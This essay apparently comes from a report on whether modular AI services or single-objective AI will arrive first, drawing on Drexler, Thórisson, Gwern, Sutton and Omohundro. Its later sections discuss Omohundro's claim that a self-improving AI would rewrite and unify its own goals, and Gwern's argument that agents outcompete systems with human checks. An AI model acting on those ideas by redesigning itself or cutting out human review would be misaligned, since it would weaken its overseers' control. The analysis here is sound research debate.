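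Tempus's problem does return when the only feedback comes at the end, as Glasmachers found with stacked modules. Hora's remedy of building in stable stages helps here too, but the stages don't have to be separate parts. A language model goes through pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and each stage leaves a working model for the next. So Simon's argument is a good reason to build a general AI in stages, but a weaker reason to expect it to consist of modules. Nor does it bear on the number of objectives, since all of Hora's sub-assemblies serve the single objective of making a watch that tells the time.

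Saltzer points out that Simon's thesis was about which complex systems survive, and that some systems start without a hierarchy and acquire one later. File systems and the names of computers on networks were flat at first. Language-model products also started with one model and gained parts later.

Hierarchy in network names also makes delegation possible. No central office could give a unique name to each of the 450 million computers then on the Internet, so the office lets one organization assign the names ending in "edu", which in turn lets MIT assign those ending in "mit.edu", and so on. Delegation applies to AI more directly than the watchmakers' story about interruptions does, because hundreds of engineers can work on a robot at the same time if each team can change its own part without asking the others.

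### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes the most detailed case that modular AI will come first. He calls his alternative to a single general agent comprehensive AI services. The argument begins with AI research itself:

1. Advances in AI let people automate human tasks one after another.
2. AI research consists of human tasks, so people will gradually automate it too.
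3. Automated research will produce more and more services, including the service of developing new ones.
4. A collection of services that can develop a service for any new task is already a general intelligence, though no single agent in it is.

Suppose a delivery company wants its robots to drive on snow. One service would interpret the request, another would suggest designs, and others would build, test and monitor the result. No service needs a goal beyond its own task. Drexler's own example is translation, which turns one text into another and then stops. A translation service might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but it would apply it only to translating.

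He expects these services to arrive before general agents, and thinks agents that redesign themselves are strictly harder to build. He also sees practical advantages in keeping development separate from use. Developers can pool millions of miles of experience a day from many self-driving cars, while each car carries only the finished software. They can also thoroughly test a stable product with a specific purpose before releasing it.

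Drexler expects a single agent with broad, open-ended goals to come after modular AI, if anyone wants one at all. His argument doesn't show that all AI trained on one objective will come later. He describes services by what they do, not by how they work inside, and considers end-to-end reinforcement learning compatible with his model, so a service could be a large network that developers trained on one objective.

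The fourth step is the most doubtful. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) discusses domains with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, which people handle with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler answers that a system that reasons this broadly could still be a service. But the review suggests that developers might get broad reasoning by training AIs in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo learned from simulated games, and that this might produce agents more easily than services. Agents would then come first, perhaps without their designers noticing.

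Slate Star Codex's review of Drexler illustrates the case for separate AI services by comparing them to machines. Evolution had to put running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately. Translation programs and Go programs were also separate in 2019, and Slate Star Codex saw no reason to combine such different jobs in one AI. Since then, developers have built language models that translate, write software and answer medical questions with one network. They didn't assemble these models from narrow services, and they trained them on several objectives in turn, so the first broadly capable systems were neither modular nor unified. This counts against both sides of the debate. Companies sell access to these models as services, as Drexler expected, but the network already had most of its range of abilities before anyone added other parts.

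### Can people connect enough modules?

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher in Reykjavik, spent years building modular systems before concluding that they wouldn't lead to general intelligence. Thórisson (2009) describes two of them in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* One helped Honda's ASIMO robot play board games with children, and the other was an artificial radio host that learned not to interrupt its guests. His group had built systems with more than 80 modules.

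The connections between modules caused the trouble, because each module relied on others sending data in particular formats, so the system couldn't reorganize itself as it learned. Some parts, such as speech recognisers, came from other companies, and Thórisson's team couldn't change them. His group had designed a method for building large systems, and after using it for a decade, he thought it could extend to millions of lines of code, but that its improvement over standard methods was linear at best. The number of possible connections grows faster than linearly, from 45 pairs among 10 modules to 3,160 among 80, although real designs use only some of them.

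Some abilities also don't fit inside any one module. *Holistic Intelligence*, by Thórisson and Nivel, gives the examples of attention, learning and awareness of time, which affect almost everything a mind does. A household robot might have good modules for laundry and cooking, but it also has to notice that the cat has jumped into the washing machine and stop what it is doing. Thórisson and Nivel expected that engineers would build systems only slightly more complex than those of 2009 before integration became "overpowering" and progress stopped.

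If they are right, a general AI made of hand-built modules will never arrive, so any unified one will come first. But language models have removed part of the difficulty. The parts of an agent product can send each other ordinary sentences, so engineers can add a search tool without redesigning every other part's input. This doesn't solve the problem of attention, because someone or something still has to decide which of 80 modules' messages matter. Teams of language models already lose information when they summarize.

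Thórisson's remedy is to build systems that write and reorganize their own code, which also isn't end-to-end training. Thórisson and Nivel assume that such a system would maximize a utility function, but their argument depends only on system-wide attention and learning. A system could have both while pursuing several objectives.

### Do agents win?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that services won't remain enough, and gives an economic reason and a technical one.

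The economic reason is that people slow machines down. If a person's checks take half the time of each stock trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. People may also make the results worse. In chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, human players at first improved on the computer's choices. By about 2007, they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

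The technical reason is that choosing actions helps a system learn. Suppose an engineer wants to know the grip force at which a box starts to crush, to within a thousandth of the gripper's range. Testing random forces would take about 1,000 boxes. If each test halves the remaining range, ten boxes are enough, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Gwern finds similar advantages in choosing which parts of an image to examine, how long to compute and how to design the network. He adds a proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

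This is a strong argument that developers will build agents, and the products of 2026 bear it out, but it is a weaker argument that those agents will have a unified objective. A modular system could give the job of choosing grip tests to a separate part with its own reward. Many of Gwern's examples, such as learned settings for compilers and for cooling data centres, are local decisions of that kind. His economic argument supports a unified objective more directly, because he says that users want the final outcome and that "everything else is a surrogate or irrelevant loss function". Companies that agree will try to train their systems' parts on that outcome, as Moonshot did with Kimi's orchestrator.

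Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to implement, may need more data and can require much more computing power to train. He claims that they eventually perform better, but even if he is right, they could arrive after modular AI.

In a 2022 post, the blogger Bayesian Investor notes that a trading program can do all its learning before anyone uses it, with people taking part in the strategic decisions, and then trade at full speed with an objective that covers only the next number it outputs. This keeps people out of the fast part without giving the program long-term goals. But Bayesian Investor accepts that the chess example makes services look temporary.

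### Computation and the bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes more broadly from seven decades of AI research that general methods eventually overtake systems built on researchers' own knowledge. Building in that knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method does better by using much more computation for search and learning. The general method keeps improving because computing power keeps getting cheaper.

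By this reasoning, general AI will develop as speech and translation did, with modular systems first and jointly trained ones later and better. Hand-designed modules contain a lot of human knowledge, including the decision to separate perception from planning. Learned modules contain less of it, but people still choose the interfaces between them.

However, Sutton argues against built-in knowledge, and a system with little of it can still have many parts or objectives. For example, he counts the statistical speech recognisers of the 1970s among the winners because they replaced rules about words and the vocal tract with computation. Those recognisers were modular, and jointly trained networks didn't beat them until 2017. Sutton also doesn't say how long each stage lasts. Search and learning took 20 years longer to win in Go than in chess.

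Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has critiqued Drexler's proposal, thinks that requiring each module's role and interfaces to be "human-comprehensible will be very uncompetitive", as quoted by Bayesian Investor. Small modules with clear roles are hard to combine into something as capable as a unified agent. Developers could use a few very powerful modules instead, but each would be harder to make safe on its own. Bayesian Investor replies that there is no general rule, since parts that people understand are easier to repair and build on. Waymo's decision to keep explicit descriptions of objects and roads inside its large driving model suggests that some developers agree.

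### Turning services into one system

Developers could build the services first and then train the whole network of them end to end, so the services and the unified system may be two stages of one project.

Suppose a company runs one language service that supplies its representation of a text to a translator, a spam filter and a program that corrects typing mistakes. Each of these can send its error back to the language service, which then learns a representation that suits all three. If the company can do this throughout its network, it can turn a modular system into a jointly trained one without starting again. The driving system UniAD uses a similar method on a small scale to train its modules together.

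The three programs' objectives may still conflict. For some parameter in the language service, the gradient of the typing program's loss might be +3 and that of the translator's loss −1. With equal weights the total is +2, so training lowers the parameter, which improves the typing program and makes the translator worse. Somebody has to choose the weights, which define the single objective. This is manageable for three programs, but doing it for thousands of services with different customers requires a common measure of value that nobody has.

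Services that belong to different companies are also unlikely to share gradients, since gradients reveal a lot about the models. Many services contain steps that pass no gradient back, so developers would need local rewards for those steps. The shared representation would become harder for people to read as it adapted to all the programs, which would remove one of the reasons for having separate services. A company that owns all its models could overcome most of these obstacles fairly quickly, so the lag might be short within one company and very long for the economy as a whole.

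### Would a system unify itself?

Everything so far assumes that people decide how unified an AI is. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable AI would unify itself. According to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), a system that can improve itself will try to clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) argues that improving its own software is especially valuable to a system with a goal, because the benefit lasts for the rest of the system's existence. But a change that accidentally altered the goal would do lasting harm, so the system has an incentive to write the goal down explicitly before changing anything. The talk adds that the system also has an incentive to remove inconsistencies that waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis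 could keep driving in circles without ever being better off.

In the talk, Omohundro says that irrational behaviour in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational. For example, the robot with three route planners could keep changing its route forever because its majority vote goes round in a circle. A robot that could redesign itself would gain by replacing the vote with one shared traffic forecast.

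Competition removes only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, while a system that studies itself can look for all its weaknesses. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, therefore calls rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves. He adds that resources should be divided among subsystems so that the last unit given to each adds the same amount to expected utility. If giving the delivery robot's planner one more unit of computing power would earn 5 points a day, and taking that unit from perception would lose 2, moving it gains 3 points a day. The system should keep moving units until the gain and the loss are equal.

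This argument is a reason to expect unified systems to arrive later than modular ones, though not much later. The first general AI could be a mixture of parts that then makes itself more unified. It would be unified in its representations and behaviour, even though no one had trained all its parts on one objective.

One objection to Omohundro's argument is that there may be no single system that could unify itself. In Drexler's model, one set of services develops the others, and no single system has both the goal and the power to change everything. The incentive Omohundro describes would then belong to the people who run the services, who may prefer several limited objectives. Another objection is that unifying parts that conflict requires choosing which objective to keep. A robot's safety module and speed module might each score better if the whole robot served that module's objective, but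 not if it served the other's.

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, makes a more general objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She accepts that there may be pressure towards consistent goals but points out that its strength is finite, so how fast it changes a given system is an empirical question. A system might also be useful while pursuing goals loosely and inconsistently. The robot might lose 1 point a day to its circular votes and 2,000 points to a redesign, which would then take more than five years to make up the loss. Omohundro himself makes an exception for improvements whose downsides are too large. Mazeika and colleagues found more consistent preferences in larger language models, but those models didn't redesign themselves, so that trend isn't evidence for this mechanism.

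### What evolved networks suggest

Two experiments with simulated evolution tested when rewarding only results produces modules. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small logic circuits by repeatedly copying the best ones with random changes. One task was to work out whether two inputs differed *and* two other inputs also differed. A second task replaced the "and" with "or".

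When the goal stayed the same, the circuits generally evolved tangled structures that solved the task. When the goal switched between the two every few generations, the circuits became modular. One part compared the first pair of inputs, another compared the second pair, and a small final part combined the answers. After a switch, only the final part had to change, so the circuits adapted very quickly. This depended on the goals sharing sub-problems.

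Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that modularity can evolve without a changing goal. They evolved networks that looked for patterns on the left and right sides of a tiny artificial retina. Networks selected for both performance and fewer or shorter connections were much more modular than networks selected for performance alone. They also adapted faster to new tasks.

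The first experiment suggests that training on one narrow, fixed objective will tend to produce parts that nobody can separate. But a general AI has to handle many tasks that share sub-problems, and modules evolved under that condition. Even a network trained on one broad objective might therefore become modular inside. The second experiment suggests that penalizing connections would encourage this, and the small multitask network trained with such a penalty did form separate groups of connections. Hardware could have the same effect, because sending data between chips takes more time and energy than moving it within one.

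These results make the claim harder to state, because the modules in them arose from a single measure of success. If general AI develops this way, the unified objective will come before the modules. But the evolved networks had at most a few dozen elements, and evolution makes random changes, unlike gradient training. In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, gradient training on varied tasks didn't divide the work well among modules without extra help.

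### How automated research could change the lag

If AI takes over more of AI research, as Drexler expects, the lag between modular and unified general AI could shrink from years to months. Suppose a modular system needs four more years of research at today's pace and a unified one needs six. If AI makes all research four times as fast after the second year, the modular system still arrives first, after two and a half years, but the unified one follows only six months later.

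The speed-up depends on the work that AI doesn't do, as in Gwern's point about trading. If people still have to do a quarter of the research, it can't go more than four times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor measure of the overall pace. If programming is 30% of a project and AI does nine-tenths of it instantly, the project takes 73% as long as before, so research is only about 1.4 times as fast.

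Training also takes time. If unifying a general AI required five training runs of three months each, and researchers needed the results of each run to plan the next, the lag would be at least 15 months, however clever the automated researchers were. They could shorten it only by finding a method that needed fewer or smaller runs.

Automated research might also help one design more than the other. AI programmers could write and maintain thousands of interfaces, which would make Thórisson's integration problem much less serious and let modular systems arrive sooner. They could easily test new services, since a service has a narrow task and often a clear score. But they could also help the single-objective design by searching for local rewards and training schedules that make joint training work, which human researchers have mostly found by trial and error. Nobody has measured which effect is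 larger.

A lag could also last because nobody wants to end it. Drexler thinks that once services can develop new services, the incentives to build self-transforming agents are "remarkably small". Bayesian Investor is less confident, and draws a comparison with a growing pizza company. The owner can supervise a few hundred employees closely, but has to let thousands make their own decisions, guided by a broad vision of the company's purpose. The effort of supervising AI services might similarly push people to give them broader goals, though probably not until the services already do their work better than people could.

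On that basis, the blog's author expected human-level services to come between a few months and a decade before human-level AI with broad goals, assuming fairly responsible developers. This is one person's estimate, and it concerns how broad an AI's goals are rather than whether its parts share one objective. A company could train all its services on a single measure, such as customer satisfaction, long before it gave any of them a broad goal.
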